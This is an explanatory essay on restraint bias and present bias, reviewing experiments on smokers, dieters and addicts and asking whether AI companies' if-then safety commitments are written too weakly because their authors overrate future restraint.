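# Restraint bias: overconfidence in future self-control and the design of commitments

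## Predicting one's own self-control, and the parts of a commitment

Restraint bias is the tendency to overestimate how well one will resist a later temptation. For example, a person who decides at ten in the evening to get up at six is wide awake, and has to guess what they will do when they are sleepy. Someone who expects trouble puts the alarm clock across the room, so that they have to get out of bed to switch it off, while someone who expects none leaves it on the nightstand and sleeps in. Psychologists and economists have studied such guesses for decades, mostly about food, cigarettes, exercise and money. The same question now comes up for companies that build artificial intelligence, several of which have promised in writing what they will do if their systems become dangerous, a situation they have not yet faced.

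### Cold and hot states

A person is in a hot state when gripped by a craving, drive or strong emotion, and in a cold state otherwise. Loewenstein's *Out of Control* (1996) sets out a theory of visceral factors, which include hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, drug craving, moods and emotions. These factors feel good or, more often, bad in themselves, and they change how much a person wants everything else. At low intensity people cope sensibly, as when a slightly sleepy person leaves work early. At moderate intensity they struggle with themselves, and may put the alarm clock across the room so that they have to get up. At the highest intensity they no longer make decisions at all, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel.

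The cold-to-hot empathy gap is the tendency of people in a cold state to underestimate how a hot state will change their choices. In a 1984 study that Loewenstein cites, Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women whether they wanted anesthesia during childbirth. A majority preferred to do without it, but most of them changed their minds once labor began, even those who had given birth before. People in a hot state also misjudge what they will want in a cold one, as when hungry people predict what they will want after a meal. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen had people choose between healthy and unhealthy snacks in advance, and found that their appetite when choosing influenced what they chose for later.

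Restraint bias is people's tendency to overestimate their capacity to control an impulse. The idea includes a claim that people who do this expose themselves to more temptation. The name comes from *The Restraint Bias*, a 2009 paper reporting four studies of hunger, craving and similar impulses. The psychologist Loran Nordgren had already written in *Thinking about Feeling* (2007) that people who think they can easily overcome temptation will take fewer precautions against it.

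Loewenstein argues that people who have been hungry thousands of times can still misjudge hunger because of how memory works. They remember that they were hungry or in pain, what brought it on, and often how strong it was, but they can't call the feeling back the way they can run a tune through their heads. In a 1993 study by Stephen Morley, 59% of people who recalled a painful event could remember at least something about the sensation, 41% could remember nothing of it, and none felt the pain again. Studies of childbirth are about evenly split on whether women later rate the pain accurately. Loewenstein's account doesn't depend on the answer, because people may know perfectly well how bad a pain was and still not be moved by it. He allows for exceptions. Thinking about the dentist, for example, can produce real dread, probably because it is so easy to picture.

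A simpler explanation is that people don't think about the hot state. Nordgren describes a hike in Italy where the group brought too little water. Nordgren blamed an empathy gap, but a colleague replied that nobody had thought about thirst. If that explanation holds in general, a reminder should fix the problem. In the experiments behind *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, Nordgren and colleagues encouraged people in a cold state to judge as if they were in a hot one, but the participants still gave too little weight to things like fatigue. Nordgren concludes that a lack of reminders is not the cause. That seems fair for these experiments, but the participants were explaining past behavior, not predicting their own, and the instruction's failure does not show that the problem was memory.

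### Present bias

Economists can get reversed plans without mentioning feelings at all. Present bias means giving extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, so that people abandon their plans when the moment comes. The standard formula for how a person values a course of action today is

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the satisfaction or discomfort felt now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are what follows in later periods. The factor δ is ordinary patience. The factor β (beta) applies equally to all later periods, and a β below 1 is present bias. While a task's cost and benefit are both in the future, β shrinks them equally, so it doesn't change how they compare. On the day of the task, β shrinks only the benefit, because the cost is immediate.

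People also have beliefs about their own β. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) use β̂ (beta-hat) for the value a person expects to have in the future. A naive person has β̂ = 1 and expects no present bias. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β and foresees all of it. A partially naive person has a β̂ between β and 1, and expects some present bias but underestimates it.

A made-up example shows how this affects a commitment. Suppose a trip to the gym costs 6 units of discomfort today and brings 8 units of health later, with δ = 1 and β = 0.5. A week ahead, going looks worthwhile, but on the day the benefit counts for only 4, so the person stays home. A naive person expects to go and so sees no need for a commitment. A sophisticated person foresees the shortfall of 2 and can agree in advance to pay a friend slightly more than 2 immediately upon skipping. A partially naive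 person with β̂ = 0.7 expects the benefit to count for 5.6, a shortfall of only 0.4, and might agree to a penalty of 1. That is too small to change the decision, so this person skips the gym, pays the friend, and ends up worse off than with no commitment.

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that even a small error in β̂ can do serious damage, because any naivete, however slight, leads a person to procrastinate severely in some circumstances.

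The two accounts overlap but are different theories. Loewenstein objected that discounting alone does not explain why some temptations overwhelm people and others don't, or why cookie shops vent baking smells into shopping malls. He also pointed out that none of the women in the childbirth study changed their minds as labor approached, only after it had started. The difference matters for companies because a firm has no appetite, so the theory of visceral factors applies to it only through the people who work there, while β can describe any decision-maker that gives extra weight to the present, whatever the reason.

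### The parts of a commitment

A commitment device is an arrangement made now that removes a later option or makes it harder or more expensive to choose. It has several parts, and overconfidence may affect them differently. For example, a smoker might leave $500 with a friend and promise to quit if the next lung test is worse than the last one.

| Part | What it settles | The smoker's version |
|---|---|---|
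| Target | What the person will do or avoid | No cigarettes for six months |
| Trigger | The event that brings the target into force | A worse result on the next lung test |
| Penalty | What the person loses by missing the target | The friend keeps the $500 |
| Discretion | What the person may judge later | Whether a puff on someone else's cigarette counts |
| Escape clause | A written exception to the target, with its conditions | A death in the family suspends the promise |
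| Amendment procedure | Who may change the terms, and how quickly | Both must agree, with a week's notice |

The last row is easy to neglect. Nordgren recounts that the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, an opium addict, hired porters to physically keep him out of opium dens. When the craving grew, he hired a second set of porters to scare off the first. His target was sound and the enforcement worked, but he had kept the power to change the arrangement whenever he liked.

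People who overestimate their future self-control tend to set the penalty too low, as in the gym example. They also see little reason to worry about discretion, loose exceptions or easy amendment, because they trust their future selves. They may set the trigger too late because they expect stopping to be easy even when they are close to the temptation.

People probably err in the opposite direction with the target, setting it too high. Nordgren found that dieters who had eaten set more ambitious weight-loss goals than hungry dieters did. In a related theoretical result, O'Donoghue and Rabin find that the more a goal matters, the more ambitious people's plans for it are, and the more likely people are to put off carrying them out. They suggest retirement saving as an example. An overconfident person might therefore write a commitment with a demanding target and very little to support it.

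Loewenstein noticed that being calm can make people either less or more likely to bind themselves. Calm people fail to predict how they will act under temptation, so they see less need for a commitment. But they also feel little sympathy for the future self who will suffer under it, which makes them more willing to commit. For example, someone planning at ten in the evening to get up at six feels little sympathy for the self who will have to do it. The theory doesn't establish which effect is stronger.

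A loose commitment can be sensible, because someone who expects surprises will want some exceptions. Readers can rarely tell from a commitment's text whether its author was being prudent or overconfident.

### The safety policies of AI companies

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on severe risks from its most capable models. Most frameworks center on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a specified capability, the company will have specified safeguards in place or stop work. METR, which evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. It dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's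 RSP v3.0*.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The trigger is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The target is to deploy such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and to store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A company that can't meet the target should neither deploy nor store the model, which in practice probably means pausing development as the trigger comes near. The commitment leaves plenty of discretion, since someone has to decide what counts as a "substantial chance", and it has no penalty unless a regulator or the public supplies one.

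These triggers now arise in practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had passed a threshold. Most of the promises to stop are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they commit to halting development when safeguards fall short. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. It singled out xAI's wording, under which the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it finds the risks "material and unjustifiable".

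### The argument in four premises

Restraint bias offers one possible reason for that softness, and a forecast about what happens next. Written out as premises, with the forecast as the last of them, the argument goes:

1. Calm people overrate their ability to resist later pressure.
2. They therefore choose weak commitments, with small penalties, wide discretion or easy exceptions, sometimes attached to targets they cannot meet.
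3. The authors of AI safety policies are in a like position, because they write before the pressure that will test the policy.
4. So those policies will give way under pressure, whether the company breaks them, uses an exception or rewrites them.

Nobody appears to have made this argument about AI policies, though a few people have come close to parts of it. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (October 2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, argued that companies would find it easier to commit early, because they give up possible future value more willingly than value they already have. He listed this as an advantage, but under the β formula it is also a reason to expect trouble keeping the commitment when the future value becomes present value. A reply to the post argued that a company that pauses only until it believes things are safe faces the same competitive pressure to resume that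 it faced before. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* complains that AI models have now done, or nearly done, things that people in 2020 would have listed as grounds for a pause, and argues that developers should act as if they had promised to pause in those cases.

Premise 3 is the most vulnerable part of the argument because the evidence on empathy gaps comes mainly from bodily drives. In 2007 Nordgren knew of only one published study that went beyond them. In that study, students agreed to perform a mime before their class a week later, and far fewer went through with it on the day. Fear of embarrassment is at least a bit closer to boardroom pressure than hunger is. The premise also doesn't need the same person to write the policy and later apply it, which counts in its favor. Loewenstein extends the empathy gap to other people, arguing that those in a cold state also underestimate what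 a hot state does to somebody else, who could be a future chief executive.

Some of the people behind these policies, however, do not seem naive. METR introduced the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), where it wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient to contain the risks.

Under rival explanations, a company could abandon its policy even if it judged its own self-control accurately. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind in a simulated race showed a stronger tendency to choose the unsafe option, and that players also responded to their opponent's previous move. The researchers interpret this as competition changing the strategic value of a risk, on top of any tendency to underestimate it. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparison of four organizations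 with public commitments to responsible AI, also attributes weakened oversight to competition. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher blames the fact that companies write their own rules and then grade themselves.

The explanations predict somewhat different drafting. Authors who overrate their company's restraint would probably give little thought to the case in which rivals press ahead, and be surprised when it happens. Authors who foresee that pressure and doubt that the company will withstand it would probably write an exception for that case. An escape clause about competitors makes a policy weaker, but it is some evidence against restraint bias in its authors, unless they also overrated how sparingly the company would use it.

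## Experiments in which people overrated their restraint

The premise that calm people overrate their ability to resist later pressure comes from experiments on individuals, most about cigarettes, drugs or food. Some experiments only compare what calm people and craving people expect, while others follow people long enough to see who gives in.

### Predicting a craving

In 2007 Badger, Loewenstein and colleagues published a study of 13 people being treated for heroin addiction with the substitute drug buprenorphine. Jarrett (2007), in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*, describes how the patients chose, over eight weeks, between sums of cash and an extra dose that would arrive five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They made some choices just before a dose, when they were craving it, and others just after. Their situation five days later would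 be the same either way, so accurate forecasters would have valued the extra dose equally both times. But the patients valued it at a median of $35 when they were satisfied and $60 when they were craving. In another part of the study, craving patients valued an immediate extra dose at a median of $75.

Present bias can't explain the gap between $35 and $60, because the delay was five days in both cases, but it could explain the gap between $60 and $75. If ordinary discounting over five days is negligible, the second gap implies a β of 0.8.

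The choices were real and these patients knew craving well, so the result is more convincing than one from 13 people would normally be. But the study measured how much they expected to want the drug, not how well they expected to hold out without it. Later work supports the simpler half of the finding, that craving changes what people will pay. In *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, patients on methadone generally bid less for items they considered more drug-related, but this reluctance weakened when they craved more.

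In 2008, Michael Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues ran a larger test, assigning 98 smokers to three groups for *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*. The smokers all smoked at least ten cigarettes a day and had no interest in quitting, according to Cancer Research UK's *Nicotine cravings hit harder than people imagine* (2008). The hot group came to a first session after 12 hours without smoking, and then held a lit cigarette without smoking it. The cold group smoked right up to the start of the session and held nothing. Both groups then named the smallest sum they would accept for delaying a cigarette by five minutes during a second session, when everyone would be craving. A comparison group came only to the second session, so the researchers could see how much craving smokers asked for when they had not already named a sum.

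At the second session, the smokers could change their price. University of Pittsburgh's *Trouble Quitting?* reports that the cold group raised theirs significantly and the hot group didn't. Nearly half of the cold smokers asked for more than they had predicted, compared with a quarter of the hot smokers, so some people misjudge their craving even while they have one. The empathy gap in this study is a tendency, since slightly more than half of the cold smokers did not raise their price.

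The hot group had already been through 12 hours of abstinence and the lit cigarette when they made their predictions, so some of their advantage may have come from knowing what the second session would be like rather than from the craving itself. But people who smoke ten or more cigarettes a day have presumably felt such cravings many times.

Both experiments show that calm people predict less craving than they will have, but neither asked people whether they would hold out and then checked. A 1994 survey by Lynch and Bonnie, which Nordgren cites, came closer. It asked high school students who smoked whether they would still be smoking in five years. Among those who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15% expected to be, and 43% were. Among pack-a-day smokers, 30% expected to be, and more than 70% were. These errors are big, but nothing shows that being calm caused them, and the teenagers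 may not have known much about addiction.

### Tired students

Loran Nordgren, Frank van Harreveld and Joop van der Pligt tried to connect such errors to behavior. Their 2009 paper, *The Restraint Bias*, contains four studies. The first two appeared earlier in Nordgren's thesis, along with an experiment on self-chosen penalties that is not in the paper.

The first study was about mental fatigue. Seventy-two students at the University of Amsterdam memorized nine-digit numbers, seeing each one for 11 seconds and holding it in mind for seven more before typing it in. One randomly chosen group did this 30 times and the other did it five times. The students then rated their control over mental fatigue by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I have more control over mental fatigue than the average person". Finally, they said what share of next semester's studying they intended to leave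 for the last week.

The thesis gives these averages for the fatigue study and for the snack study that followed it:

| Measure | Hot group | Cold group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fatigue study (72 students)* | *Tired* | *Rested* | |
| How tiring the task was, 1 to 7 | 5.17 | 3.87 | below .001 |
| Belief in own control over fatigue, 1 to 7 | 5.09 | 5.60 | .005 |
| Studying left for the last week | 52.7% | 59.4% | .04 |
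| *Snack study (79 cafeteria visitors)* | *Hungry* | *Full* | |
| Hunger, 1 to 7 | 4.88 | 2.43 | .001 |
| Belief in own control over hunger, 1 to 7 | 4.32 | 4.91 | .01 |
| Rank of the chosen snack (7 = favorite) | 5.47 | 6.21 | .002 |
| Brought the snack back | 60% | 39% | .06 |

The rested students thought they had more control over fatigue than the tired students did, and they planned to leave more of their work to the end. Students who rated their control higher also planned more cramming, with a correlation of .48. The question about study plans probably raised everyone's answers, because it began by telling students that many of their peers do more than half of their studying in the last week. Both groups read it, though, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

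The study found that rested and tired students differed in their beliefs and plans, but nobody followed them through the semester to see how they studied. As Nordgren acknowledges, it also doesn't show that the rested students were the ones who were wrong. The tired students may have been too pessimistic. Smokers at the height of a craving, for example, tend to expect it to keep getting worse until they smoke, but cravings usually fade by themselves.

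### Snacks outside a cafeteria

For the second study, the researchers set up a booth outside a busy cafeteria at lunchtime. They stopped some people on the way in, who were hungry, and others on the way out, who were full. Each person ranked seven snacks, which ranged from raisins to chocolate bars, and picked one to take away. They could eat it whenever they liked, but anyone who brought it back a week later would get four euros and keep the snack. The snacks were worth about 35 cents each, far less than the reward. Stickers on the snacks kept people from eating one and returning a replacement. Of the 91 participants, 12 did not intend to come back, mostly because they would be elsewhere, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

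Cafeteria visitors chose a snack to try to resist for a week, with money as the reward for succeeding. The best outcome was to take their favorite and resist it, but anyone who doubted they could do that was better off with a less tempting snack. Hungry people generally took their second or third favorite, while full people took their first or second and so exposed themselves to more temptation. The difference is more striking because hunger alone should push people toward their favorites. In the experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, hungry people leaned toward unhealthy snacks even when choosing for the following week. The results probably differ because the money gave the cafeteria visitors a reason to think about resisting.

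The return rates come closest to measuring actual failure. All 79 people had said they would bring the snack back, and 39 did. Both groups seem to have overestimated their restraint, since 40% of the hungry people failed too. The difference between the groups is less certain. The p-value of .06 means that a gap at least this large would turn up about six times in a hundred if the two groups were alike. The percentages are consistent with 24 of 40 hungry people and 15 of 39 full people returning the snack. On those counts, one more returned snack in the hungry group would have lowered the p-value to about .03, and one fewer would have raised it to about .09. Kellogg School of Management's *The power of temptation* (2009), a press release from Nordgren's employer, nevertheless called the full group "significantly less likely" to return their snacks.

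A missing snack doesn't prove a lapse either, because someone who lost theirs, forgot about it or decided that four euros wasn't worth the trip was counted the same as someone who ate it.

Nordgren argues that beliefs about self-control explain the link between hunger and choice of snack. That is hard to establish because people answered the questionnaire about their self-control after choosing, and someone who has just picked a chocolate bar has a reason to say that cravings are easy to control. The statistical test of this explanation also gave p = .07, short of the usual .05 threshold. The researchers didn't assign people to be hungry or full, so people arriving and people leaving may have differed in other ways.

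### Smokers and a fake test

The third study deals with these problems by changing people's beliefs directly. The researchers gave 53 student smokers a sham test of impulse control and told them, at random, that their capacity for it was high or low. National Geographic's *People who think they are more restrained are more likely to succumb* reports that the smokers tended to believe their results. They could then win money by not smoking while they watched the film *Coffee and Cigarettes*, which lasts 95 minutes according to Scientific American. They chose how close to keep a cigarette, and the prize rose from the smallest, for leaving it in another room, through having it on the desk and in the hand, to the largest, for having it unlit in the mouth.

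On average, smokers who believed they had low control left the cigarette on the desk, while those who believed they had high control held it in their hand. About 33% of the high-control group smoked during the film, compared with just over 11% of the low-control group, according to Live Science's *Temptation Harder to Resist Than You Think, Study Suggests*.

Because participants were randomly assigned their results, the two groups should have had about the same real self-control. The difference in how much temptation they accepted must therefore come from what the researchers told them. This is the only one of the four studies that can support such a causal claim, and it covers the whole sequence from belief to exposure to failure. But the evidence for the last step is weak. If the 53 people were split as evenly as possible, about nine smoked in one group and three in the other. A chi-square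 test on those counts gives p ≈ .06.

It's also unclear whether the good news made one group reckless or the bad news made the other careful. Restraint bias is supposed to affect people who have had no feedback, so a third group given none would have shown whether ordinary smokers behave more like the confident group or the cautious one.

The confident smokers may not have chosen badly. Two thirds of them got through the film and won their prize. If everyone in each group had made the group's average choice, holding the cigarette would have won more on average, even with the extra failures, as long as its prize was at least about a third larger than the prize for leaving it on the desk. Whether exposure to temptation is a mistake depends on the consequences of a lapse. These students lost only a prize, but a person trying to quit would be harmed by the lapse itself.

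### People who had just quit

Jarrett (2009) reports in *Step away from the cookie jar!* that the fourth study's 55 participants came from a program for quitting smoking and had all gone at least three weeks without a cigarette. Those who rated their impulse control highly made less effort to avoid temptation. They were less likely to ask others not to smoke near them, and more likely to spend time with smokers, keep cigarettes around and think they could have an occasional one without relapsing. Four months later, they were also more likely to have gone back to smoking.

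The smoking study is the most realistic of the four, and relapse is a more serious outcome than a lost prize or a missing snack. But the study is correlational. People who keep cigarettes at home and see no harm in an occasional one may just be half-hearted about quitting, in which case they would relapse more often whatever they thought of their willpower.

The word "inflated", which *The Restraint Bias* uses for the quitters' beliefs, is also a problem. The researchers measured how confident each person was, but a quitter has some grounds for confidence after three weeks without smoking. To know how inflated that confidence was, the researchers would also have needed a separate measure of the person's self-control.

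People can also relapse without having been overconfident, because they can foresee growing tired of the effort and still be worn down by it. *Ex-smokers who relapse may simply be tired of the effort*, in *Addiction*, describes a study of almost 2,000 ex-smokers in four countries, most of whom had quit years earlier. Two years later, 9.2% were smoking again. Those who had said at the start that they were very tired of trying to stay quit had 1.64 times the odds of relapse compared with those who were not.

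### Sample sizes and replications

The four studies had between 53 and 79 participants each, most of them students. Only fairly large differences reach the usual threshold of p = .05 in samples of that size, so the ones that do will tend to overstate the true effect. The differences in belief between hot and cold groups are fairly solid (p = .005 and .01), and so is the difference in which snack people picked. The evidence is weaker for measures closer to actual failures of self-control, which are the reason to worry about overconfidence.

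The thesis also contains some small reporting errors. It gives standard deviations of 1.32 and 1.50 percentage points for the share of studying left to the last week. If those were right, a gap of nearly seven points would be highly significant rather than borderline. Standard deviations ten times as large would roughly match the reported test, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The degrees of freedom are wrong throughout for comparisons of two groups, although the p-values look about right after correcting for this. These errors don't change the conclusions, but they are a reason for other researchers to repeat the studies.

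No direct replication of any of the four restraint bias studies, successful or failed, appears to have been published. A related theory, ego depletion, is that using self-control wears it out, so that people do worse on the next task that calls for it. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants and found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which is close to nothing. People's beliefs about willpower made no difference to the result. Restraint bias doesn't depend on ego depletion, because the fatigue study only needed the students to feel tired, and they did. But that study used a similar kind of task on far fewer people and found a gap in beliefs of about two thirds of a standard deviation. It would not be surprising if a large replication found a much smaller gap.

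The self-ratings are another weak point. People who agree that they have more control than the average person are describing their self-image, and no later event can prove them wrong. It would have been better to ask people how likely they were to bring the snack back, or to get through the film, and compare their answers with what they did. Participants in the snack study were asked whether they intended to bring the snack back, which is close, but doesn't show how likely they thought they were to succeed. Someone who thinks they have a 60% chance of resisting can honestly say that they intend to.

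*Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals* (2022) examined people who could commit in advance to a larger, later reward before a smaller, earlier one could tempt them. Smokers took less account than other participants of the risk that they would change their minds. The researchers attributed part of this difference to people who said they valued the later reward more than their choices implied (p = .04). This is probably the closest there is to independent support for the idea that misjudging oneself leads to too little commitment. The smokers weren't craving during the test, so the study can't show whether a craving would have made them more careful.

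Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. *Beyond Resistance* (2026) reanalyzed four datasets in which 559 people reported on their daily desires more than 32,000 times in all. People high in self-control had fewer conflicts between their desires and their goals, and they were selective about which desires they pursued. Psychologists usually measure trait self-control by self-report, so people who report good self-control meet less temptation in these data, while those who reported it in Nordgren's snack and quitter studies accepted more temptation. Both could be true if some people describe themselves accurately and others don't. But a high opinion of one's own self-control is then not much of a warning sign by itself, which makes the random feedback in the film study more valuable.

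The effects of a hot state also seem fairly specific. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, a 2022 review, covers experiments on whether going without something makes people less willing to wait for money. Some of the smoking studies found that abstinence increased impatience, and others found no effect. In one, 28 smokers who had gone 24 hours without a cigarette became more impatient about hypothetical money but not about money they might really receive. Similarly, Nordgren found that hungry people judged impulsive eating less harshly than full people did, but not impulsive behavior in general. Experiencing one temptation may therefore not make people less overconfident about resisting others.

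### When confidence helps

Much research finds that self-efficacy, the belief that one can bring about a desired result, is good for self-control. Nordgren cites earlier studies in which it influenced both weight loss and success in quitting smoking. In one of the thesis experiments, smokers who were craving a cigarette had less self-efficacy and less intention of quitting than smokers who weren't. This suggests that confidence may be the reason smokers try to quit when they aren't craving a cigarette, even if that confidence is exaggerated.

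Nordgren replies that a realistic belief about one's self-control is best, because people who think they have none won't bother to try, while people who think they have plenty won't take precautions. According to the thesis, even the hot groups rated their control above the middle of the scale, which suggests that a little more humility would not have discouraged them.

This seems right for temptations that people can avoid, such as chocolate in the kitchen cupboard. Doubting yourself is useful if it makes you leave the chocolate at the shop. It's less clear for pressures that people can't avoid. A student facing a week of exams can't choose to skip the fatigue, and doubt may only make it easier to give up. The experiments also don't show what level of confidence is best, because every group's average rating fell between 4.3 and 5.6 on a seven-point scale, and no group really thought itself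 helpless.

Alcoholics Anonymous goes much further. Its first step asks alcoholics to admit that they are powerless over alcohol, and its meetings repeat the idea often. Nordgren thinks the repetition may be a sign that, once the craving fades, people drift back toward believing they can handle alcohol. If so, a single warning won't do much for someone who is calm most of the time. The researchers said it was urgent to find out whether lasting changes in such beliefs are possible.

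### From smokers to business leaders

In 2009 Nordgren suggested that the finding might apply well beyond smoking and eating. A Kellogg School of Management press release quotes Nordgren as saying that a system that assumes people will control themselves will fall prey to restraint bias, and that one might ask how far "we need oversight or regulatory guidelines for business and political leaders". The release opened with Ponzi schemes and political affairs, and listed greed among the impulses the research had examined.

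The four studies dealt with fatigue, hunger and cigarettes, and none tested greed. The snack and film studies used money, as did the experiments on buprenorphine and delayed smoking, but only as a reward for resisting something else or a way to measure how much people wanted it. A business leader's temptation is often the money itself. However, Nordgren said that the study had focused on personal behavior, and raised the point about leaders as a question.

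Research on empathy gaps has since moved slightly beyond bodily drives. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, a brain-imaging study from 2013, applied the idea to disgust by looking at what people would pay to avoid eating unpleasant food. It also cites work on social pain. This research makes it somewhat more plausible that a calm executive would misjudge the pull of fear or humiliation. It provides little evidence about slower pressures, such as months of falling behind a competitor, which may never put anyone in a hot state.

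The participants in all these experiments also decided alone and for themselves, whereas an executive has colleagues, a board and usually lawyers. Cautious colleagues could correct an executive's overconfidence, but a company could also make it worse if it tends to promote the people who are surest of themselves. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

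## People who set their own penalties

Premise 2 of the argument about AI policies is that people who overestimate their restraint go on to choose weak commitments. A smoker who holds a cigarette throughout a film is choosing to face temptation, which is not quite the same as choosing a weak commitment. A few studies are more directly relevant to the premise because their participants decided how much they would lose if they failed.

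### A fee for breaking three weeks of abstinence

Nordgren's thesis includes a direct test in which people set their own penalties. Sixty men at the University of Amsterdam sat in cubicles and watched a ten-minute film, either an erotic one or a fashion show. They then read a pamphlet about a fertility study that would pay 500 euros to anyone who went three weeks without sex or masturbation before donating sperm, with tests to detect cheating. Anyone who wanted to join had to choose a fee, from 0 to 30 euros, to pay if he signed up and then failed. Six men weren't interested, which left 54.

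The aroused men chose an average fee of 7.63 euros, compared with 5.37 for the unaroused men (p = .003). They also rated their control over sexual desire lower, at 4.82 out of 7 compared with 5.44. Across both groups, men who thought they had more control tended to choose smaller fees (a correlation of −.54).

Premise 2 predicts this result. Someone who doubts he will succeed and sees the fee only as money he may lose should want a lower fee. The aroused men had more doubts but chose a higher fee, so they probably saw it as a way to motivate themselves. They got that idea from the pamphlet, which told them the fee would help them comply.

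The fertility study was fictitious, so nobody abstained, failed or paid, and the experiment measured only intentions. The experiment also can't show which fee was right, because the aroused men, like the tired students, may have been too pessimistic about their self-control.

Another problem is that the fees were small. A man who failed would already miss out on 500 euros, so the fee raised his total loss to about 508 euros in one group and 505 in the other. If 500 euros won't keep someone abstinent, a few more are unlikely to. The pamphlet also said that the fee would cover the researchers' costs, and that men could choose their own because some students had less money than others. Some men may have named a sum that seemed fair or affordable. Both groups read the same pamphlet, so this doesn't explain the gap between them, but it makes the fees a poor guide to how strong a commitment each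 man thought he needed.

### Bolder targets

The thesis also has an experiment on targets. Nordgren recruited 69 people who smoked more than five cigarettes a day and randomly assigned them to smoke just before arriving or to go without for at least two hours. Those who had gone without then watched ten minutes of *Coffee and Cigarettes* with one of their own unlit cigarettes in their mouths. Everyone rated how far they agreed that in three years they would no longer smoke. Those who had just smoked averaged 5.27 out of 7, and those who had gone without averaged 4.46 (p = .04).

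Nordgren describes this as satisfied smokers setting more ambitious goals. But the statement sounds as much like a forecast as a goal, and agreeing with it didn't commit anyone to anything. Also, only the craving group saw the film clip, in which two people smoke continuously while talking about how much they love cigarettes. The clip itself might discourage people from quitting, whether or not they were craving a cigarette.

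At a commercial weight-loss program, 307 members wrote down how much they planned to lose in the coming week. Those who weren't hungry planned to lose 900 grams on average, the mildly hungry 776 grams, and the hungriest 570 grams. The members had lost an average of 516 grams the week before, so only the hungriest set a target close to their recent results. Nordgren didn't control who was hungry, and members who weren't hungry may have had good reason to aim high because they were finding the diet easy. However, the three groups had lost similar amounts the week before.

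Together, the experiments suggest that calm people choose harder targets and smaller penalties. That would be a bad combination, because a harder target usually needs a stronger incentive. But the two findings come from different people facing different temptations, and no participant in the thesis set both a target and a penalty for the same promise.

### Why being nearly right can be worst

The partially naive gym-goer in the earlier example set a penalty that was too small, and ended up worse off than with none. *Futile Attempts at Self-Control* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2009) shows that the damage can be greatest when a person's beliefs are only slightly wrong. In its model, a person decides today how large the penalty for giving in tomorrow will be, and larger penalties are harder to arrange. One example is a gambler who can ask casinos to refuse them entry. The more casinos the gambler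 signs up with, the longer the drive to one that will still let them in, but each request is a nuisance. The gambler therefore stops when the drive seems just long enough to keep them at home. A gambler who underestimates the temptation stops too soon, and still gambles after going to the trouble of both the requests and the drive.

A made-up example shows how the size of the mistake matters. Suppose a task takes a woman 10 units of effort on the day and brings her 12 units of benefit later. Planning ahead, she sees a gain of 2. Her β is 0.6, so on the day the benefit counts for only 7.2, and she will skip the task unless she faces an immediate penalty of at least 2.8. (If the penalty came later, β would shrink it too, and it would have to be about 4.7.) She sets the smallest penalty she expects to work, which is 10 − 12β̂, or zero if that is negative, where β̂ is what she believes her β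 to be.

| β she expects | Penalty she sets | What she does on the day | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Skips the task | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | Skips the task and pays | −0.4 |
| 0.65 | 2.2 | Skips the task and pays | −2.2 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | Does the task | +2 |

The woman who expects a β of 0.65 understands herself almost perfectly but has the worst outcome, losing more than she could have gained from the task. The woman who expects no present bias also skips the task but loses nothing. Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that teaching people about their own weakness can therefore harm them if they remain partly overconfident. Nordgren's advice to hold realistic beliefs about self-control is sound in this model, but becoming only somewhat more realistic may not help.

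Underestimating her self-control would do her much less harm than overestimating it. If she thought her β was 0.5, she would set a penalty of 4, do the task and gain the same 2. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's version she would gain a little less, because a larger penalty takes more to arrange, and if she were extremely pessimistic she might decide that self-control was not worth the trouble. A modest safety margin would therefore be enough for the woman who expects a β of 0.65, since her penalty is only 0.6 too small, but the woman who expects 0.8 would have to set seven times the penalty she thinks she needs.

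Neither adds a margin, because each is certain about her β. Suppose instead that a woman whose β is 0.6 thinks it could be either 0.6 or 0.8, and that arranging a penalty costs half its size. She will choose the penalty of 2.8 if she thinks 0.6 is more likely. If she thinks 0.8 is more likely, she will choose the penalty of 0.4 and risk it being too small. So the worst outcomes come from being certain of the wrong β, and some doubt protects people if they give enough weight to the true one.

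The result depends on other assumptions too. If penalties come only in round sizes, such as 1 or 3, someone who thinks she needs 2.2 has to round up to 3, and succeeds. The result also assumes that she either does the task or doesn't. A smoker whose penalty is too small to make them quit might still cut down, and be better off for it. Heidhues and Kőszegi also try a different theory of temptation, in which resisting is unpleasant in itself and a penalty makes the tempting option less attractive. People then have a reason to set a larger penalty than the minimum they think they need, so someone who is nearly right about the temptation usually sets one that works.

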